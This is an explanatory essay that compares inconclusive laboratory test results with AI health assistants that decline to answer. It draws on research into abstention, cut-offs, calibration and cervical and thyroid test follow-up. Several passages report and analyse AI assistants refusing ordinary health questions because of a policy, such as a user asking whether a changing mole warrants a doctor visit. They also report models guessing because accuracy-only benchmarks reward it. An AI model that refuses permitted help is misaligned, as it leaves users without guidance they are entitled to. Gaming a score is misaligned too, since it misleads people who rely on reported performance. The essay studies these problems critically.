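# What indeterminate laboratory results can teach about AI health assistants that decline to answer

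## What is an indeterminate result, and what does it mean for an AI assistant to decline?

An inconclusive result is a medical test result that is neither positive nor negative. A needle biopsy may collect too few cells to examine, or a blood value may fall in a range where sick and healthy people overlap. The frequency varies by test, and the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guidance page for researchers who publish studies of test accuracy, cites figures of up to 40%. Medical laboratories have dealt with such results for decades, and there are now definitions, standard wordings, follow-up routines, regulations and court rulings that cover them.

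AI health assistants now face a similar situation. These chat programs answer medical questions with a large language model, a system trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. A decline is any reply that does not give the medical judgement the user wanted, whatever reason it gives and whether or not it refers the user to a doctor. Laboratories handle an inconclusive result according to why it is inconclusive, and the response to a decline ought to depend on its cause too.

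### How a result changes a probability

Researchers judge a test against the best available method of establishing whether someone has the disease. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Even when a test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%, what a positive result means for one patient also depends on how likely the disease was before the test, which doctors call the pre-test probability.

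The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a given result occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. With the test just described, 99% of sick people and 5% of healthy people get a positive result, so the ratio for a positive is about 20. To find a patient's probability of disease after the test, a clinician converts the pre-test probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the product back into a probability.

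Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, uses the example of iron deficiency in a population where one person in ten has it, so the odds before testing are 1 to 9. A result with a likelihood ratio of 21 raises the odds to 21 to 9, which is 21 chances in 30, or 70%. A result with a ratio of 0.009 lowers the probability to about 0.1%. A result with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25%, well above the initial 10% but well short of 70%. With a ratio of 1, the odds would stay at 1 to 9, and the doctor would know no more than before the test.

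### The kinds of inconclusive result

In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) set out the classification that most later work on the subject cites. They complained that investigators either dropped patients with inconclusive results from their studies or put those results in the wrong cells of a table that had room only for positives and negatives. They proposed adding a third row and distinguished three kinds of result that could go in it.

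A result is uninterpretable when the test was not good enough to read. For instance, a cervical smear may show no cells from the cervical canal because of inflammation or poor sampling.

An intermediate result is readable and shifts the probability of disease, but by less than a positive or negative result would. For example, one scheme for patients with acute breathlessness uses brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that the heart releases under strain. A value below 167 nanograms per litre suggests that the patient does not have heart failure, and a value above 462 suggests that they do. Values in between are inconclusive, though a doctor would reasonably worry more about 450 than about 180.

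An indeterminate result, in the strict sense, has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it leaves the probability of disease about where it was. The usual example is a needle biopsy of a thyroid nodule in which the features of benign and malignant growths overlap. Whether this example meets the definition depends on how often such nodules turn out to be cancer, and a pathologist's inability to tell the two apart does not show that the ratio is 1. If these nodules turn out to be cancer more often than nodules in general, the result is intermediate, even if the report calls it indeterminate.

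The term "indeterminate" is used loosely. The EQUATOR Network's page defines it as any result that is neither positive nor negative. HIV laboratories have called a Western blot, which shows proteins as bands on a strip, indeterminate when some bands appear but too few for a positive result. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, found researchers using terms for such results interchangeably, and added a simpler division to the older one. They call a result invalid if the test failed or the result is missing, and valid if the test worked but the answer is not clearly positive or negative.

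Repeating a test is usually more useful after an invalid result than after a valid but indeterminate one. If skin bacteria contaminated a urine culture, a fresh sample will probably settle the matter. If a BNP test gave 300, a second one should give roughly 300 again, so the doctor needs a different examination. But some invalid results recur because their cause lies in the patient. An appendix tucked behind the bowel, for example, will be as hard to see on the next ultrasound. The failure can even be informative, since heavy calcium deposits on a heart valve both spoil the image and are part of the disease. Valid results can also change on repetition, because, as Landsheer points out, scores near a cut-off are unstable. A small random variation can move the second measurement across the cut-off, producing a clear-looking answer with almost no new information. Something similar can happen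 with a chat assistant, whose replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a user who asks again and gets an answer has not necessarily got a better-founded one.

### Why an AI assistant declines

Research on language models mostly uses one word, abstention, for every kind of declining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer and traces it to three sources: the question, the model's knowledge and human values. In the paper's formal version, each source gets a score between 0 and 1. A zero on any of them produces a full decline, and values in between can produce a partial one, such as a disclaimer followed by a guess. The output is a single number, so a system that passes on only that number leaves out the reason for it.

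For medical use, it helps to have separate words for different kinds of declining. Abstention means declining because the system is too uncertain or lacks information. Refusal means declining because a rule or policy forbids the answer. Deferral means declining and passing the case to a named person or service, which can happen for any of the reasons below.

| Reason for the decline | Nearest laboratory counterpart | What might change the outcome |
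|---|---|---|
| The input is unusable | Uninterpretable result | A better photo, scan or description |
| Information is missing | No exact match; a specimen that arrives without the patient's history comes closest | An answer to a follow-up question |
| The evidence does not settle the question | Intermediate or indeterminate result | A different kind of examination |
| The question is outside the system's scope | A test the laboratory does not perform | Another system or a specialist |
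| A policy forbids the answer | No kind of result; a test the laboratory does not offer | A different provider, or a professional |

The comparison with laboratory tests is weakest when information is missing. A machine that measures potassium gives the same figure whatever the request form contains, but an assistant's judgement may depend heavily on the background information it receives. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, gave the model GPT-4.1 photographs from hospital skin consultations. The correct diagnosis was among its top three guesses in 24.65% of cases with the photographs alone, and in 38.93% when the referring clinicians' notes were included. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the notes also helped the other four models in the study.

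Some test designers already treat missing information as a separate condition. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, delete key details from exam questions and give the model a way to decline. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) distinguishes questions whose correct option has been removed from questions that no longer contain enough information to answer. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object to a choice between only answering and abstaining because it merges cases that one more fact might resolve with cases that need a clinician. Simel and colleagues had objected to the two-row table for much the same reason.

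The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because the user gets no answer in either case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort the reasons models give for not complying into lack of capacity, policy and ethics, with a further category for replies that give no reason. Their prompts were harmful requests rather than medical ones, but the distinction between "cannot" and "may not" applies to both. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, covers the "cannot" side. It counts a reply as abstention when the model recognises that the answer is unknown or beyond its knowledge. A laboratory can likewise lack the equipment for a test, or have the equipment but not offer the test, and sending more blood will not help in either case.

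OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, show how a "may not" can arise. They prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule applies to those who build on OpenAI's models, and a cautious builder might make a health tool refuse personal questions. It does not require ChatGPT itself to refuse health questions. When similar wording caused concern in 2025, OpenAI told CTV News that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand health information. OpenAI has also given its own models instructions of this type. According to phosseini's summary of an earlier Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, a model responding to a user who felt dizzy was to list common causes and recommend a professional, but not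 to diagnose.

### What a chat assistant lacks

A laboratory specimen has known requirements, such as the type of tube, the volume and the maximum age, which a technician can check before running the test. A conversation is never complete in this way, because there is always another question to ask. Yang and Wu tested three models on 50 cases from DDXPlus, an existing collection of synthetic patients. They showed the models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence in each case, without telling them how much remained. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in half of the cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT 5.6 Terra in 2%.

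Models also commonly make the opposite error of filling the gap with a guess. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a check in which researchers told models not to infer facts about a patient's condition that they had not been given, and not to move on before the current step of a procedure was complete. Each model still made at least one error in more than a third of its responses on average.

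A general chat assistant also has no validated cut-off for when it should answer, whereas the BNP limits came from measurements in patients whose diagnoses doctors later established. Different models draw the line in different places. In Yang and Wu's experiment, the three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level.

A laboratory report usually goes to a clinician who chose the test, knows roughly how likely the disease was beforehand and can order the next examination. An AI assistant's reply usually goes straight to the person with the symptom, who may have none of that knowledge. A decline therefore needs to explain more than an inconclusive laboratory result does.

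### The changing mole

Suppose a user notices that a mole on her calf has become darker and wider over three months. She sends a photo of it to an AI assistant and asks whether she should see a doctor. The assistant replies that it cannot assess the mole. This reply is consistent with at least three situations.

If the photo is blurred, the result is uninterpretable, and the obvious remedy is another photo in better light. But the line between readable and unreadable is less firm here than with a contaminated culture. *Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) used SCIN, a public collection of skin photos that people took themselves, mostly of rashes and other everyday conditions. Three dermatologists had judged whether each of 688 cases was good enough to grade. They split on 331 and all rejected only 45. Engel's software checks for the fine lines of the skin surface, which vanish when a picture is out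 of focus. But he also cites an earlier analysis of the collection in which dermatologists' confidence depended more on context than on sharpness. A somewhat blurred photo with a good history may still be readable.

Or the photo is sharp but the mole is borderline, with some features that suggest melanoma and others that suggest a harmless spot. Another photo taken the same day should look the same, so she needs someone to examine the mole through a magnifying instrument or remove it for the microscope. An assistant must recognise such cases before it can decline to answer, and some models show little sign of doing so. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three low- and mid-priced models to rate their confidence from one to five on 318 cases from the same collection. Each model's average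 confidence in its leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, and it hardly varied with how sure the dermatologists had been. With so little variation, no confidence cut-off would separate the borderline moles from the rest. The study left out the most capable models, which may do better.

A borderline photo should not reassure her. If it is indeterminate in the strict sense, it leaves her at the pre-test probability, and a recent change in a mole is itself a reason for a doctor to look at it. The sensible answer to her question may therefore be yes, even though the photo has settled nothing.

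In the remaining situation, a policy forbids diagnosis. The assistant would give the same reply even if the picture were excellent and the mole plainly harmless or plainly alarming, so the reply carries no information about her skin. She can't know this unless the assistant tells her. She asked only whether to see a doctor, and a rule against diagnosing need not prevent an assistant from answering that.

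## How is the line drawn between an answer and no answer?

A blood test returns a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as positive. A single cut-off gives every patient an answer. To create an inconclusive range, test designers use two cut-offs, such as the BNP limits of 167 and 462, and leave the values in between undecided. General practitioners surveyed for Shinkins's doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies*, found two cut-offs more helpful than one.

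### Three ways to place two cut-offs

Landsheer compared three methods for setting cut-offs on a blood test for creatine kinase, a muscle enzyme whose level tends to be higher in women who carry the gene defect that causes Duchenne muscular dystrophy. He fitted bell-shaped curves to results from 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers and derived the cut-offs from those curves.

In the two-graph ROC method, the researcher first picks a sensitivity and a specificity, often 95% each. (A receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, plot shows how a test's errors change as its cut-off moves.) At 95%, the researcher sets the lower cut-off so that only 5% of carriers score below it, and the upper cut-off so that only 5% of non-carriers score above it.

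The grey zone method, from Coste and Pouchot, starts from the medical decision. The clinician specifies how probable the disease must be to justify treatment and how improbable it must be to safely stop looking. These two figures and the pre-test probability determine the likelihood ratio a result needs to count as positive or negative. The likelihood ratios in the iron deficiency example came from this method. Coste and Pouchot thought a missed case so serious that they set the limit for ruling the deficiency out very low. With these limits and a test that was only moderately good, 185 of 210 children (88%) were left without an answer.

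Landsheer's own method, the uncertain interval, starts at the score where the curves for the two groups cross and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. The interval extends to either side of that score for as long as a cut-off placed inside it would do little better than chance. Of the three methods, only this one is designed to find indeterminate results in the strict sense. The other two also leave undecided many scores that shift the probability a good deal, though not far enough to meet the target.

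| Method | Women left undecided | Correct among those decided | Correct among all women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| Two-graph ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% |
| Grey zone | 42% | 89% | 51% |
| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% |

The first two methods are six percentage points more accurate than the single cut-off, but they give about half of the women no answer. The two-graph method also misses its target of 95% specificity. It allows false positives in 5% of all non-carriers, but 65% of non-carriers fall in its inconclusive band. Of every 100 non-carriers, 35 get an answer and 5 of those answers are false positives, so the specificity among women who get an answer is 86%. Anyone who promises an error rate for a test with an inconclusive range has to say whether the rate applies to everyone or only to the people who get an answer.

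The pre-test probability matters too, and only the grey zone method takes it into account. Landsheer calculates that with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, a positive result means a 95% chance of disease if half of the patients have it, but only 68% if one in ten does. To reach 95% in the second group, a positive result would need a likelihood ratio of 171 instead of 19. Patients in a hospital clinic have usually been referred, so their pre-test probability is often far higher than the general public's. Cut-offs that work in the clinic would therefore produce many more false alarms among chat assistant users.

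### What the middle row can contain

Once a test has an inconclusive range, researchers must decide what to do with the people whose results fall in it. Shinkins and colleagues use data from a hospital clinic for patients with blood in their urine, who had CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract. The table compares the scan results with the patients' true disease status.

| Scan result | Bladder cancer | No bladder cancer |
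|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Five scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer. The clinic's researchers reported these separately, as Shinkins and colleagues recommend for invalid results.

Researchers commonly drop the middle row as well. The scan then detects 130 of 138 cancers, a sensitivity of 94%, and correctly rules out cancer in 497 of 498 people without it, a specificity of almost 100%. Of the 131 positive results, 130 are correct. These figures are excellent, but they exclude the 111 of 747 people who got no clear answer.

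Two further statistics would alert a reader to the dropped row. Test yield is the share of results that went into the calculation, here 85%. Effectiveness is the share of all results that are correct, here 84%, compared with 99% when the row is dropped. Shinkins and colleagues doubt that adding these statistics helps much, since readers tend to look only at the familiar measures.

They would rather group inconclusive results by what happens to the patients next. The clinic's researchers were considering the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bladder through a thin, bendable tube. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need the more invasive rigid cystoscopy, so their results are counted as positive. Sensitivity is then 95% (140 of 148 cancers), but specificity drops to 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive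 result who have the disease, falls from 99% to 58%.

This second calculation describes the clinic's workload fairly, but it doesn't show that patients with an inconclusive scan were less likely to have cancer. An inconclusive scan occurred in 10 of the 148 people with cancer (6.8%) and in 101 of the 599 without it (16.9%). The likelihood ratio is 6.8 divided by 16.9, or about 0.40. A patient at this clinic had a 20% chance of bladder cancer before the scan and a 9% chance (10 in 111) after an inconclusive one. The ratio is imprecise because it rests on only ten cancers, but a standard 95% confidence interval, from about 0.2 to 0.75, lies entirely below 1.

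The inconclusive scans were intermediate results that lowered the risk of cancer from 20% to 9%, which is still far too high to ignore. A patient who took "inconclusive" to mean that the scan had revealed nothing would go on believing the risk was 20%, more than twice the real figure.

Readers of the medical literature can seldom do this calculation for other tests. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 accuracy studies reported inconclusive results adequately. Landsheer cites a review of 120 studies of CT coronary angiography, a heart scan. Unreadable results occurred in 109 of the studies, but only 26 gave enough detail to fill in a three-row table.

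### What it costs to decline

The 95% level in the two-graph method is a convention, while the grey zone method leaves the clinician to decide how much certainty is enough. Shinkins concludes in her thesis that such methods should be adapted to account for how much worse some outcomes are than others. Decision theory has a simple rule for doing this.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. A missed case costs C_FN (for false negative), a false alarm costs C_FP (for false positive), and declining to answer costs d, which covers the price and delay of the next step. A correct answer costs nothing. The expected cost of each option is then:

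- answering "no disease": p × C_FN
- answering "disease": (1 − p) × C_FP
- declining: d

Declining is the best option when d is smaller than both other amounts, that is, when p lies between d/C_FN and 1 − d/C_FP.

Suppose a missed case carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 5 and a decline 1. The lower limit is 1/100 and the upper limit is 1 − 1/5, so the system should decline whenever the probability of disease is between 1% and 80%. This range is lopsided because a missed case is so much worse than a false alarm. It shrinks quickly as the penalty for declining rises. At a penalty of 3 it runs from 3% to 40%, and at about 4.8 it disappears. Above that, the system should always answer, and the best single cut-off is 5/105, just under 5%.

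With the first set of costs, an inconclusive CT scan is well inside the band because it leaves a 9% chance of cancer. A negative scan is also inside the band, since 8 of the 505 people with one (1.6%) had cancer. Patients with either result should therefore have a further examination. If the examination cost 2 instead of 1, the band would start at 2% and a negative scan would be enough to stop testing, so the reported result alone does not determine what to do next.

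The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition machines. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost model and gives the rule's general form: abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the case in which both kinds of error cost 1 and a rejection costs c. The machine answers only if the probability is above 1 − c or below c. If c is 0.2, a probability of 88% leads to the same answer as one of 96%, because both are above 80%. The estimated probability therefore only has to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each cut-off. This is fairly easy at 80% but very hard at 1%, where the system must distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

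Ten years later, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) proposed a similar scheme for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They advised doctors to withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", to treat straight away when it is above a "test-treatment threshold", and to order a test only in between. They derived both thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Their middle option is always a specific test, whereas Chow's d is just a number, which is easy to set too low by assuming that everyone who gets no answer will go on to the next step.

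The woman with the changing mole asked whether she should see a doctor. A false "yes" leads to one unnecessary visit, and so does a decline that sends her to the doctor. Under the cost rule, d therefore equals C_FP, and the band in which declining makes sense disappears because its upper limit is zero. The assistant can never do better by declining than by telling her to go. If a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a wasted visit, the assistant should tell her to go whenever the probability of melanoma is above about 1%. If she had asked whether the mole was melanoma, there would be a band in which declining made sense, because a false "yes" would cause fear and perhaps an unnecessary operation, which is worse than being sent to a doctor.

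### Selective prediction

In machine learning, selective prediction means allowing a system to decline to answer. Such a system has two parts, a predictor that produces an answer and a selector that determines whether to release it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual selector, which compares an uncertainty score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers selective risk.

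*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that moving the threshold from one extreme to the other produces a risk–coverage curve, and that the area under the curve is a popular summary of how well the system selects. A smaller area is better. The CT scan gives two points on such a curve. At 85% coverage, 9 of 636 answers are wrong, a risk of 1.4%. If the radiologist had to answer every time and called all the inconclusive scans negative, coverage would be 100% and 19 of 747 answers would be wrong, a risk of 2.5%.

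Coverage is thus the same quantity as test yield. A company that reports only the accuracy of the answers its assistant gave is doing the same thing as researchers who drop the inconclusive row. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models on 500 factual questions under two conditions. In one, the prompt told the model to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". In the other, a program outside the model released the model's best guess only if its estimated chance of being correct was above 50%. With the prompt, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. With the program, they answered 46%, and 71% were right. The prompt therefore looks better if only accuracy is reported.

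Whether the prompt or the program is better depends on how much harm an error does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calculates net benefit as coverage × (1 − risk − t), where t is the probability of being correct above which an answer is worth giving. At t = 0.5, Moon's averages give 0.025 for the prompt and 0.092 for the program, so the program is better. If errors were more harmful and t were 0.75, the program's answers, at 71% accuracy, would be worse than none, while the prompt's few answers would still do slightly more good than harm.

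*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts two systems to the same coverage before comparing their risk, so that the comparison fairly reflects how well each one chooses which questions to answer. Moon made a similar comparison and found no clear difference between the two conditions, so the program's advantage probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better.

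Effectiveness has the opposite flaw. It treats an inconclusive result as a wrong one, so guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. If the radiologist called all 111 inconclusive scans negative, effectiveness would rise from 84% to 97%, but missed cancers would also rise, from 8 to 18. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of AI tests in general. Most popular tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", and developers tune their models to score well on them.

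Kalai and colleagues propose that the test should announce a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses L points and a correct one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct exceeds t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. According to *Answer or Abstain* (2026), this is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. However, a single penalty treats all errors alike, which would be a poor fit for medicine. An assistant that is 95% sure a mole is harmless would pass the 90% threshold and say so. But the other 5% might be melanoma, and under the cost rule above the assistant would keep quiet or recommend a visit.

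### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Machcha and colleagues apply it to medical exam questions. They set aside 30% of the questions and record the probability that the model gives to the correct option for each. They then find the level that this probability reached in 90% of cases. If the level is 15%, the set for each new question includes every option to which the model gives at least 15%. For example, if the model gives 70% to one diagnosis, 20% to a second and 5% each to two others, the set contains the first two.

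A set with one member can serve as an answer, and a larger set as a reason to decline. The larger set is more useful than a bare decline because it shows which possibilities remain. A weak model can meet the 90% target as well as a strong one, but it needs larger sets. In Machcha and colleagues' experiments, larger sets were associated with lower accuracy, so set size was a reasonable signal of uncertainty.

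The guarantee is an average over all questions, so answers from one-member sets may be wrong more often than one time in ten. It also requires that new questions resemble the ones set aside. The standard method needs a fixed list of options, like those on an exam, which a conversation about a sore knee doesn't provide. It also needs the model's internal probabilities, which OpenAI did not make available for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave those models out of this part of the study.

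### Can a model's confidence serve as the probability?

All of these rules assume that the system has a good estimate of p. A language model can output a confidence in words or numbers, but somebody has to check whether it is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are wrong.

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a value of 0.25 means the two differ by 25 percentage points on average.

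Training may contribute to poor calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and less so afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that one cause is a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right, because it does not penalize lucky guesses. They added a reward based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and found that it improved both accuracy and calibration.

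Results for recent models on medical questions are mixed. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third for accuracy and first for calibration. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on the ultrasound cases in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, with a calibration error of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model can evidently be well calibrated on written questions but poorly calibrated on images.

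The ultrasound researchers also put each case to the models 20 times and measured how consistent the replies were. One consistency measure cut Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error to 0.12 but hardly helped Claude, whose error remained at 0.27. This check is limited because a model can make the same mistake 20 times. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a study of older models, found that the internal probability of an answer was generally a better guide to whether the answer was correct than the confidence the model expressed.

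Every model in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tended to be overconfident, and calibration error ranged from under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o to over 40 for the smallest model.

A model's confidence can be too high or too low and still be useful, as long as it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 60% of the time when it reports 80%, a conversion table can correct it. No table can help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, which is a more serious problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a comparison on blistering diseases of the mouth, may show the milder problem. Claude Opus 4.7 had a calibration error of 0.25 and Gemini 3 Pro one of 0.08, yet their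 Brier scores, which also reflect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, were about the same. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found the more serious problem in ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, whose confidence had no significant correlation with whether they were right.

These studies measure the probability that an answer is correct, but the cost rule requires the probability of a particular disease. They also report averages across all levels of confidence. An average error of 8 points may be tolerable near a cut-off of 80%, but it is little evidence of whether a model can recognise a 1% risk of melanoma. Newer models may well be better calibrated, but someone would have to test them at such low probabilities to find out.

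It is also not enough to tell a model where the line is. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt and put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining every time. In the smaller models Moon tested, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed it by less than one percentage point. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a model is applying the threshold because it often declines after such an instruction.

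Training can help. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence on questions about medical images, and the models made fewer wrong recommendations because they abstained when unsure. The other option is to keep the threshold outside the model, as Moon's program did, and correct the model's confidence using questions with known answers. For one model at a threshold of 75%, 200 such questions were enough for the program to do better than always abstaining, but 100 were not.

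The correction does not always carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated the program on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, it answered too often and did worse than if it had never answered. When the collections were swapped, it erred only by being too cautious. An assistant for the public would need a correction based on people like its users and their eventual diagnoses, which chat services do not normally receive.

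## How do laboratories report inconclusive results and follow them up?

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to declining to answer, but that penalty is only right if someone follows up. Laboratories try to ensure that someone does. The medical societies that write their guidelines decide in advance what should follow each kind of inconclusive result, and they attach that step to a named category on the report. The routines differ considerably among five common tests, mainly because the tests become inconclusive for different reasons.

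### Cervical smears

In a Pap test, a cytologist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *HPV Cotesting of Unsatisfactory Papanicolaou Tests*, explain that a liquid-based sample counts as unsatisfactory when the cytologist sees nothing abnormal and either the sample contains fewer than 5,000 squamous cells (the flat cells that line the surface) or something such as blood hides more than 75% of them. Abnormal cells can reveal a problem even in a poor sample, but not seeing any doesn't rule one out.

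ASCCP, the US professional society for cervical screening, estimates that about 2% of screening samples are unsatisfactory. It recommends repeating the test as soon as convenient and within four months. If the second sample is also unsatisfactory, the woman should have a colposcopy, in which a doctor inspects the cervix through a magnifying instrument and can take biopsies. Until 2023, ASCCP recommended waiting at least two months before repeating the test. It dropped the wait because it was unnecessary and could harm women who had cancer.

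Repeat examinations are usually normal. At NYU Langone Health in New York, 1,496 of 65,641 Pap tests (2.3%) were unsatisfactory between 2017 and 2021. Chen and colleagues had later results for 592 women who had also been tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer. The later examination was normal in 502 women (85%) and unsatisfactory again in 36 (6%). Another 31 had atypical cells, 18 had low-grade lesions and five had high-grade lesions, the kind that can turn into cancer.

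Chen and colleagues disagree with ASCCP about whether to trust a negative HPV result from an unsatisfactory sample. They found high-grade lesions in 3 of the 53 women with a positive HPV test (5.7%) and 2 of the 539 with a negative one (0.4%), so they suggest that women who test negative could safely wait longer than four months. ASCCP does not accept the negative result because the sample may have held too little material for either test. The two missed cases favour ASCCP's view. Both women tested positive on a second HPV test, 12 and 30 days after the first, which looks more like a poor first sample than a new infection. Another 406 women with a negative HPV result had no recorded follow-up, so the number of lesions among them is unknown.

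The other inconclusive category is atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, or ASC-US. The sample is adequate and some cells look slightly abnormal, but not enough for the cytologist to report a lesion. According to *High-risk human papillomavirus genotyping in women with atypical squamous cells*, this category accounts for 1.5–5.7% of all screening results. The laboratory runs an HPV test on the fluid left in the vial, so the woman does not have to come back to give a new sample. This is called a reflex test because the first result triggers it automatically.

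In ALTS, a large US trial, 50.6% of the women with ASC-US had a positive HPV test and 5.1% had severe precancer or cancer. The HPV test was positive in 95.9% of those with moderate precancer or worse. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, gives the five-year risk of a high-grade lesion or cancer after ASC-US as 18% with a positive HPV test and 1.1% with a negative one. The HPV test therefore separates women with ASC-US into two groups with very different risks, and those who test negative can usually wait three years for their next screening.

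Follow-up after a positive HPV test depends on the woman's history. ASCCP's guideline recommends colposcopy if her immediate risk of severe precancer or cancer is at least 4%. AAFP's *ASCCP Management Guidelines for Abnormal Cervical Cancer Screening*, a summary for US family doctors, gives an example in which ASC-US with a positive HPV test carries a risk of 4.4%, which is high enough for colposcopy. If her last routine HPV test was negative, the same two results carry a risk of only about 2%, because her pre-test probability was lower, and she can come back in a year instead.

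This sequence is now reversing. ASCCP (2026) reports that under new US federal guidance on cervical screening, the HPV test is the preferred first test and cytology becomes the reflex test. The guidance also allows women to collect their own sample. A woman whose self-collected sample tests positive typically has to see a clinician, because a laboratory can run a reflex test only if it already has suitable material.

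### Thyroid biopsies

Doctors investigate a lump in the thyroid gland by drawing out cells through a fine needle. *The 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (2023) sorts the samples into six categories: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance, follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy and malignant. Each category comes with an average risk of cancer and an expected range, so a doctor unfamiliar with the term "atypia of undetermined significance" can still judge how concerned to be.

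A thyroid biopsy is nondiagnostic when the sample has too few cells or when clotting or drying has spoiled them. *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* gives the expected frequency of nondiagnostic results as 3–11%. The usual next step is to repeat the biopsy with ultrasound guidance. Radiopaedia's *Bethesda system for reporting thyroid cytopathology* estimates that a repeat biopsy produces a diagnosis about 70% of the time. The same page gives the risk of cancer after a nondiagnostic biopsy as about 13%, so a nondiagnostic result doesn't mean the nodule is benign.

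Some thyroid nodules give nondiagnostic biopsy results every time. If such a nodule does not look highly suspicious on ultrasound, the American Thyroid Association's *DTC Thyroid Nodules*, a short version of its 2015 guideline, advises close observation or surgery. The association's newer guideline no longer covers nodules in adults (*2025 American Thyroid Association Management Guidelines for Adult Patients*, 2026).

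The next two categories are about equally common but call for different follow-up. Atypia of undetermined significance makes up about 9.6% of thyroid biopsies and follicular neoplasm 10.1%, according to pooled estimates in *Clinical and ultrasound-based optimization of post-FNA management decisions*. *Educational Case*, a teaching article on thyroid nodules, puts the risk of cancer at 22% for atypia and 30% for follicular neoplasm. For atypia it recommends a repeat biopsy or a molecular test, which looks for cancer-related mutations in the cells. For follicular neoplasm it recommends a molecular test or removal of half the thyroid.

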